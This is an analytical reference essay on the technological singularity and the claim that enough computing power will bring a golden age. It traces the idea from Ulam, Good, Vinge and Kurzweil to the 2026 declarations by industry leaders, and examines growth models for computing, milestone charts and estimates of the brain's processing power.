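# The technological singularity and the promise that enough computing power will bring a golden age

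## The claim and its origins

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that earlier ways of predicting or managing human affairs stop working. In most versions of the idea, people build artificial intelligence (AI) that is more intelligent than they are, and the AI then takes over much of the work of invention. A mathematician used the word this way in the 1950s, in a memoir of a colleague. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized it in the 1980s and 1990s, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership in 2005, with predicted dates.

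The golden-age claim is a more hopeful belief that grew up alongside the idea of the singularity. It holds that once computing power passes a threshold, usually the estimated power of the human brain, abundance, health and general social improvement will quickly follow. This goes well beyond predicting a singularity. A singularity could turn out terribly, as Vinge thought it might, and life could become much better without one.

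### Three meanings of one word

In physics, a singularity is a place where the equations stop working. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* compares it to dividing by zero. Inside a black hole, gravity becomes so strong that the usual description of spacetime no longer makes sense, and nobody outside can see in because no light escapes. As a metaphor for history, the singularity can mean several things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distinguished three of them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he had helped found.

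One meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change. Technology helps to make more technology, so change speeds up, and the change a person has seen in their lifetime is a poor guide to how much is coming. The strong version of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so a forecaster could predict fairly precisely when a given invention, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky classed Kurzweil as a proponent of this view.

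Another version of the claim is that the singularity limits prediction. Human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and once something more intelligent takes over, the future becomes strange in a way that better gadgets alone would not make it. The strong form, which Yudkowsky associated with Vinge, is that nobody can foresee anything beyond that point. He illustrated it with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, since knowing where it will move requires playing at its level. The example does not fully support the strong form, because someone who cannot foresee a single move can still foresee that Deep Blue will win if they know what it is built to do. People could not make even that kind of prediction about a superhuman machine whose aims were uncertain.

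The remaining meaning is an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can design better machines cause machine intelligence to rise rapidly. In this version, progress departs upwards from the smooth curve because the designers keep improving and work at the speed of electronics.

Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these ideas support each other while the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's growth curve in computing to 2099 assumes that superhuman machines will not change the curve or make the future unpredictable. The golden-age claim is particularly hard to reconcile with an unpredictable future, because nobody can know that life after the singularity will be good without knowing what it will be like.

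### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this context is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician. Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam's sentence paraphrases the conversation and does not record which of them said what. It does not mention thinking machines or promise a golden age. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might lose interest in abstract science, and a page later he says von Neumann had thought it extremely likely that a new calamity would soon follow the Second World War.

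The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later retellings often omit this condition. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

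Vinge wrote of a coming singularity in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 and set out the full case ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essential ingredient is greater-than-human intelligence. Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so along with their users, links with computers close enough to make their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because of this trend, and wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", a window that has about four years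 left.

Vinge did not think fast hardware would be enough. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the ever more complex work of chip design, hardware performance would level off, and people would be left with very powerful machines that never became self-aware. Vinge said people would probably see this world *without* a singularity as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. He took the phrase from the biologist Gunther Stent's 1969 book, *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*.

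Vinge wrote that a singularity could be "pretty bad" and named human extinction as one possibility. He did not believe that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, or that rules strict enough to make it safe would survive competition from machines without them. He had hoped that improving human minds would be safer than building artificial ones, but ended up unsure of that too. Near the end he described a best case, in which humans become their own successors and there is a golden age that includes progress and even immortality. But he argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and that after enough growth it may have little sympathy left for the person it started as.

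Kurzweil is the first in this line to present a good outcome as the expected one. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, dates he derived from a general law of accelerating technology and repeated in a sequel in 2024. The book discusses dangers, but its main message, as Kahn recounts in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), is that people will escape the limits of their biological bodies and brains by merging with their machines. Kurzweil has not changed his mind. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes AI as something people made and as a way of "expanding who we are". In the same collection, the philosopher Susan Schneider raises much the same concern as Vinge, that after too many enhancements, whoever remains may no longer be you.

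The hopeful version of the claim came late. Ulam made no promise, Good attached a condition to his, and Vinge feared the worst and treated a happy ending as the most anyone could ask for.

### Operations, and two kinds of growth

Arguments about computing power use two measures that look alike. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Comparisons with the brain usually use FLOP/s because they concern how fast the brain works. Training compute, the total computation used to build an AI model, is measured in FLOP.

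A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period. If it doubles every two years, it is 32 times larger after ten years, about a thousand times larger after twenty and about a million times larger after forty. It never becomes infinite, and no date on the curve is special, because the quantity always doubles over the next two years.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. Suppose the rate is proportional to the quantity's current size, x. Then dx/dt = kx², where t is time and k is a constant, and the solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is a fixed date. If T is twenty years away, the quantity starts out growing at 5% a year. It doubles in ten years, by which time it is growing at 10% a year, then doubles again in five years, then in two and a half, and so on, with infinitely many doublings before T. The formula therefore has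 a singularity, in the mathematical sense, at T. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail at some point before then.

A steady exponential curve has no singularity, so anyone who uses such a curve to date the technological singularity has to bring in a threshold from somewhere else. In the golden-age claim, that threshold comes from the brain.

### Six links

Set out in full, the golden-age claim runs as follows:

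1. Computing power passes that of the human brain.
2. This yields machines more intelligent than people.
3. The machines speed up progress in AI itself.
4. Discoveries multiply.
5. The economy surges.
6. Lives improve, and do so for people in general.

Any of these can be true while the next one is false. Computers could become powerful without becoming intelligent, as in Vinge's scenario where they never wake up. Discoveries can pile up faster than anyone can use them. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 AI-written mathematical papers in October 2026, some mathematicians told Kahn that working through the proofs would take months, perhaps years. An economy can also grow a great deal while most people gain little.

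If each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding, and the links are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% a link, it is about 53%. Each link needs about an 89% chance for the whole chain to reach even odds. A conclusion that depends on all six links can therefore be unlikely even when each link is likely.

That is an illustration, not an estimate. The links are plainly not independent. A machine that can do AI research can probably do some chemistry as well, and if all six links held or failed together, the whole chain would have an 80% chance of holding. A more careful calculation would use the probability of each link given that the earlier ones have held. Multiplying those probabilities is valid even if the links depend on each other, but nobody has good figures for them. The step in which machines speed up AI may also be unnecessary, since machines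 somewhat more intelligent than people might make many more discoveries without ever improving themselves. Without that step, five links at 80% give 33%. There are ways round other links too, such as Vinge's biological route, which doesn't need a computer to match a brain. A sceptic can also make almost any forecast look absurd by dividing it into enough steps, since ten steps at 80% give only 11%.

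One success is limited evidence for the whole chain. On the same made-up figures, certainty that computing power had passed the brain's would raise the chain's probability only from 26% to 33%. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related point about self-improving AI in a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He takes the possibility seriously but sees no milestone a company could reach in the laboratory that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

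### The declarations of 2026

In 2026, several leaders of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun or nearly begun. They were not all referring to the same step in the argument that more computing power will lead to a golden age.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast published on 25 July that "We're now, like, in the singularity", and that he expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", as TechCentral (2026) reported. This comes closest to the golden-age claim, because it joins the singularity's arrival to a good outcome. He is less clear about what has arrived. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI was beginning to help people build better AI. He said explicitly that this was different from a system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy.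 Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, rightly calls that a narrower claim than the one that made headlines. Altman had also predicted in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, in *„Чаках това през целия си живот“*. By that forecast, Good's ultraintelligent machine need not exist yet.

Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity" and repeated it in a post on X on 22 July. He reasoned, according to the Israeli site Srugim in *מאסק ואלטמן*, that AI is already superhuman in many fields. But chess computers have been superhuman at chess since the 1990s without improving themselves or anything else, so AI's present ability, even in many fields, is not enough to support the claim.

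Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, saying on 20 May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". In Shivam's account, he treated the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in March that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability in all areas, was effectively here. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* noted that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The two statements are compatible, because a machine could match people without setting off runaway improvement in AI.

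Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was that new sign-ups to Stripe were up 50% on the year before and that incorporations through its company-formation service had more than doubled. Kahn also cites an analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found a 20% jump in one-person firms since 2025 and almost no change in the formation of larger ones. Starting a company alone has clearly become easier, but counts of new firms don't measure how much those firms add to total output.

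The most carefully argued declaration came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. "The singularity is here," he said, according to the text he published as Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*. He defined the singularity as a drastic acceleration of overall scientific and technical progress, to a pace that people struggle to follow, and quoted Vinge in support. His evidence was that AI had helped solve old mathematical problems, design viruses and drug candidates, and run laboratory equipment. He called these the "first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier, which is a much weaker claim than that the singularity has arrived.

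Clark also did not mean that AI now builds its own successors unaided. In June, in a conversation that Wisdom of Crowds published as *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, he had said that, if pressed, he would name 2028 as the year for that. His claim in Bangkok concerns the fourth link, the multiplying of discoveries. He also made a forecast about the fifth, describing a scenario of very rapid US growth that he admitted "sounds very outlandish", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). He did not promise the sixth. He expected "great wealth and potentially great peril", and chose to speak mainly about the wealth and how countries might share it.

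The replies to Altman and Musk mostly held them to the older and stricter meaning. Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, answered, "No, and nor does Altman". He was referring to Altman's recent remark that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Both replies are strong against the claim that Good's explosion is under way, but weaker against Clark, who spoke later and meant accelerating change. He would need to show that science as a whole has sped up, and even a long list of striking results does not measure that.

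The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the declarations more credit. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought that current systems cannot keep learning. He compared working with one to having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. He also doubted that anyone would notice the moment of crossing into the singularity, just as a person falling into a black hole passes the point of no return while everything around them still looks the same.

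Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, told TechCentral that a good sign of a singularity would be AI that materially speeds up the creation of better AI. Convincing conversation is a poor sign, he said, because a model can imitate a person without being able to improve itself. Some leading laboratories now speak seriously of automating much of the work of creating better AI, and Rosman said that some version of the singularity increasingly feels like "an eventuality". He would not confidently say that it has begun. He added that the companies will at first hold the evidence that could settle the question, and outsiders will partly depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

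## Growth in computing power and its extrapolation

People who claim that computers will surpass the human brain usually start from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Transistors are the tiny switches that carry out a computer's operations. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. Moore's law describes what engineers achieved, and nothing in physics requires it to continue. It also describes the number of transistors on a chip, not how much computing a given amount of money buys.

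Price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, is the broader measure. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted it for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. His series starts with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census and runs through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to chips, the fifth technology and the only one that Moore's law covers. He estimated that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies by the same factor, steady exponential growth is a straight line, but Kurzweil's line bent upwards because the doubling time was shrinking.

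Kurzweil called the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. He argued that information-based technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next and because success attracts more money. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Another technology then takes over, and the overall growth continues. He therefore expected Moore's law to end by 2019 without slowing the growth of computing. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next.

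Kurzweil applied the law to biological evolution and to technical change as a whole, whose pace he thought was doubling every decade. He expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001, with the first hundred years' worth arriving within 25 years. That period ended in January 2026, but nobody can say whether the forecast came true, because progress, unlike computing power, has no unit of measurement.

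### What the equations assume

In Kurzweil's model, V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially, and the model produces no singularity.

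Kurzweil gets a line that bends upwards by assuming that spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, so N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to N times V. The solution becomes a constant multiplied by exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, contains this derivation. The 2001 essay describes the same curve, but the exponent in its formula rises only with the square of time, which is slower. In both versions the extra speed comes entirely from the assumption about spending, so the model goes back to an ordinary exponential if spending levels off.

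For computing power to reach infinity at a finite date requires a stronger assumption. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, since a better circuit and a better algorithm multiply each other's effects. With the constants set to one, computing power V depends on knowledge W as V = e^W. If people produce knowledge at a steady pace, V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W and V = −1/t, which becomes infinite as t rises from negative values to 0.

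Moravec and Kurzweil explain the same historical growth in computing power in ways that imply different futures. In Kurzweil's basic model, computers have been helping to design computers all along, and growth stays exponential. In Moravec's model, people did the design work, and growth becomes hyperbolic when machines take over. A record of steady exponential growth fits both explanations, so it cannot be used to choose between their predictions.

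Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But he found that much weaker feedback still produces a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) used dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1. The solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but the date depends heavily on the exponent. If computing power currently doubles every two years, it would become infinite in about three years with an exponent of 2, about 29 years with 1.1, and about 290 years with 1.01. A small error in fitting the exponent to old data could therefore move the date by centuries.

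Kurzweil's appendix includes these power laws too. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, and he thought the data fitted a double exponential better. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's double exponential grows this way, so his equations do not give a date for the singularity.

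### Knees and S-curves

Kurzweil often says that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", which he defines in the opening chapter of his 2005 book as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who has criticised Kurzweil for two decades, replied that exponential curves have no knees. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) points out that the apparent bend moves with the scale of the vertical axis and disappears on a logarithmic axis.

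Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, reasonably answers that the knee depends on the consequences of growth. His example is the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The later growth from 10 million to 80 million looks identical on a logarithmic chart, but it changed the world. He is right, but this means that a forecaster cannot locate the knee from the curve alone, without knowing how much computing power it takes to change the world.

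The more serious problem is that the early part of an S-curve looks almost exponential. The standard S-curve is X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. When X is 1% of the ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is only 1% higher than X, a gap that measurement error would easily hide. The gap is 11% when X is at 10% of the ceiling, and at the halfway point the exponential is twice as high as X. A good exponential fit therefore shows that the ceiling is probably at least several times the present level, but not whether it is ten times or a billion times that level.

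Modis tried to estimate how much growth in computing was left. He argued that a process cannot have a serious impact on society until it has reached about 10% of its final size, so if computing already has such an impact, its ceiling must be fairly close. From three examples, he concluded that the ceiling is at most 14 times higher than the knee of the growth curve. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level.

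That forecast failed. Intel's Poulson processor, which Modis cited as evidence of a slowdown, had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion on a single piece of silicon, about 26 times as many. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 32, so although the H100 is more specialised than the chips on Modis's chart, Moore's law predicted this growth much better than his S-curve. The seedling rule was also a poor guide to computing. Computers were already changing offices, banks and armies in 1989, when Intel's leading processor had about 1.2 million transistors.

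Modis also used US oil production as a model case. Cumulative production looked exponential for almost a century and then followed an S-curve closely. But soon after he wrote, drilling in shale rock sent annual output up again, and in 2018 it passed the record set in 1970. This fits Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls. But output had fallen for most of the four decades before shale took over, which shows a weakness in his argument, since a new technology can arrive too late to keep the curve smooth.

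Computing has done better than oil, moving to a new technology four times since 1890 without a comparable slump. This record is stronger evidence for Kurzweil than a smooth curve alone would be. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves sits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that computing has ultimate physical limits but thinks it will not approach them this century. He also accepted in 2006 that anyone extending an exponential has to check that new technologies are available to support it and will not run out of room. This condition makes the law of accelerating returns depend on fallible engineering judgements about particular technologies.

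People were extending such curves to infinity long before computers existed. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

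Kurzweil fitted a formula to his twentieth-century data: log₁₀S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula implies that price-performance was doubling about every 14 months in 2000 and would be doubling every 11 months by 2023, when $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second, his 2005 figure for the human brain.

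Price-performance has kept improving, but much more slowly than doubling every 11 months. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that for the graphics processors used in AI it was doubling about every 2.1 years. That is an improvement of about 27 times over a decade, compared with about 2,000 times at the 11-month rate. The 2.1-year figure compares chips doing arithmetic at the same precision, and AI developers have gained more speed by using shorter, less precise numbers. But this has a limit, because a number stored in four bits can't be shortened much further.

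The largest AI machines have grown far faster than the chips inside them have improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019, while their hardware cost and power needs had both doubled every year. At those rates, the leading machine became 16 times as powerful and eight times as expensive over three years. Performance per dollar therefore only doubled, and the rest of the growth came from higher spending.

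Training compute has grown faster still. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that it had been growing four- to fivefold a year for the leading models. Developers were buying better chips, but they were also buying more of them and running them for longer on a single model, so the total grew faster than computers improved.

Spending cannot go on growing like this for long. The largest system that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025, Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. They calculated that, on the same trends, the leading system of 2030 would cost about $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Five more years at that rate would raise the cost of one machine to around $7 trillion, almost a quarter of current annual US GDP. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept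 improving at their recent pace, the most powerful machine would double in performance every two or three years instead of every nine months.

An explosively growing economy could pay for more computing power. But that economic growth is a later step in the golden-age argument, so a forecaster cannot assume it when arguing that computing power will keep growing. In Kurzweil's model, exponential growth in spending makes price-performance improve faster and faster. Spending on AI hardware rose enormously in the years up to 2023, but the improvement in price-performance did not speed up as his formula required.

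### Counting milestones

Price-performance doesn't show whether technology in general is accelerating. To argue that it is, Kurzweil used charts of the major events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the computer, in which the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades. An obvious objection is that whoever draws the chart chooses the events. Kurzweil answered it in his 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, all of which show events becoming more frequent towards the present.

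Much of Kurzweil's material came from his critic Modis, who distilled 28 milestones from thirteen sources in 2002. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, writes that Kurzweil's charts present the data behind those milestones. Using several lists protects against one person's whims but not against a bias that everyone shares, and people of every period remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls wondering whether anyone would have heard of Facebook or the internet in a thousand years, after someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet.

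Modis thinks a short list of only the greatest events largely avoids this problem, but his own lists still involve a good deal of judgement. He dates the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago in the earlier list and to 700,000 years ago in the later one. The later list also draws on 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited.

He turned the milestones into a forecast by defining an event's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones are about equally important, so the complexity each one adds is I/ΔT, where I is the shared importance and ΔT is the gap that follows. The resulting curve depends entirely on these gaps, so a different choice of events would give a different curve.

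Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his data. He dates one milestone, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, to 1995. The exponential predicted five more after it, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next two for 2033 and 2078. In a paper based on a 2021 talk, Modis reported that none of the five had appeared and concluded that change was about to slow down.

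Modis soon had to revise that conclusion. By 2025 he was counting the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, the transistor and the printing press. According to his dates, it came 28 years after the internet, whereas the S-curve had predicted 38 years and the exponential 14. The S-curve was closer, but still off by a decade. Modis has since fitted a new curve, which predicts that the next milestone will come around 2050 and that change will slow from now on. One new event is limited evidence, particularly because Modis himself decides whether it counts as a milestone.

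A bigger problem with the exponential is that, as Modis noted in 2012, it implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Even on a generous view of recent AI, 2025 did not bring several separate changes on the scale of nuclear energy or the internet. If milestones are a fair measure of change, change has not accelerated as fast as the exponential requires.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objected to the way Kurzweil drew his chart. Both axes are logarithmic, and one measures time back from the present. Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, that such a chart will always seem to place the singularity "now". Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short of the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly thought someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have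 concluded the same about 1800.

Modis's earlier list makes it possible to check this. From the invention of writing onwards, the gap between each milestone and the next takes up between 41% and 90% of the time from that milestone to 2000. If someone had drawn the chart in 1800, using only the milestones before that date, the gaps would have taken up between 45% and 93% of the time left until 1800. The two charts would look much the same, and in each the milestones would seem to come faster and faster towards the year it was drawn. There are only a handful of points, but they support Kelly. Moving the present by two centuries hardly changes the position of events that happened thousands of years ago, and those make up most of the line.

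In his reply, Kurzweil conceded that exponential growth is smooth, that the singularity is "not a discrete event", and that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart whose time axis is logarithmic. He said the milestone charts were only meant to show that change had accelerated. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and said it did not involve infinity. He still defended extending a line when the time axis is linear, as in his charts of price-performance. His predicted dates therefore depend on how fast price-performance improves and on how much computing power a machine needs to match a human brain.

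## Estimates of the brain's processing power and the dates they gave

Researchers estimate the brain's processing power by working out how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work. They can't measure it directly, because the brain doesn't run a program whose steps they could count. Some start with a small part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computing power it needs to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between brain cells.

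The estimates also use different units. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, counted computer instructions, Kurzweil counted "calculations", and more recent work uses FLOP/s. These units are not equivalent, since an instruction may only fetch a number from memory, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is an accessible part of the brain, and robot builders had already written programs that do much the same work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each signalling edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100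 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has roughly 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess processing was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Moravec suggested that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the match does little to confirm the estimate. The computing power that a skill requires also depends heavily on how good the program is. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament against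 strong human players while running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the least reliable step. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he first estimated 10^12 in the 1970s, by comparing switching in brains and in circuits. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He then scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

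Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, argued in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina may be a poor guide to the dense three-dimensional network behind thought, because it is flat, highly optimised and unusually regular. Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume. He admitted that his figure could be too high if the retina had evolved to be packed efficiently because it must be thin and transparent, or too low if other brain tissue had more room to improve.

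### Counting signals

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied the number of neurons in the brain (10^11) by the number of synapses, or junctions between neurons, on each (5 × 10^3), the signals crossing each synapse per second (10^2) and the information in each signal (5 bits). This gave 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He regarded this as close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the noise, and much of that activity may be redundant. He took the lower end of his range, 10^14, from Moravec.

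Sandberg used a similar method to get 10^16 instructions per second. He divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into about 10^8 columns of neurons. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal counts as one instruction, the total is 10^16.

Both men assumed 100 signals a second, which now looks far too high as an average, partly because of the brain's limited energy supply. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* estimates that moving a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so a brain running on 10 watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 of these steps a second. Bostrom's numbers imply that 5 × 10^16 signals cross synapses every second. The comparison is rough, because one impulse can reach many synapses within a millimetre, but more recent estimates of firing rates are also much lower, at around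 one signal a second. At that rate, Bostrom's product falls to 2.5 × 10^15.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil preferred to scale up from parts of the brain, and he added two regions to the retina, which Moravec had used. Lloyd Watts, who built computer models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10^4 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, needed 10^8 calculations per second, which suggests 10^15 for the whole brain. Kurzweil thought the agreement between these results supported the method, and he adopted 10^16 to be cautious. But all three regions deal with the senses or movement, so their agreement is weak evidence of how much computation reasoning or language takes.

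Kurzweil thought that copying a particular person's mind would take more computing power. He estimated that the brain's connections carry 10^16 signals a second in total, and he allowed 10^3 calculations per signal to capture the complicated behaviour inside neurons, which gives 10^19 calculations a second. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he lowered his main figure for the brain to 10^14, largely because neurons fire much less often than he had assumed.

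Joseph Carlsmith produced the most thorough estimate, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith compared four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from parts of the brain, using its energy supply to set a physical upper limit, and examining communication between its cells. Modelling the mechanisms gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

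| Estimate | Method | Main figure, operations per second | Range | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 | None | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | None | Home computers before 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses × signals × bits for the upper end, Moravec's retina for the lower | None | 10^14 to 10^17 | Supercomputers in 2004–2008 (lower end) or 2015–2024 (upper end) |
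| Kurzweil, 2005 | Several brain regions, scaled up | 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^16; 10^19 to copy a person | $1,000 of hardware around 2020; human-level AI by 2029 |
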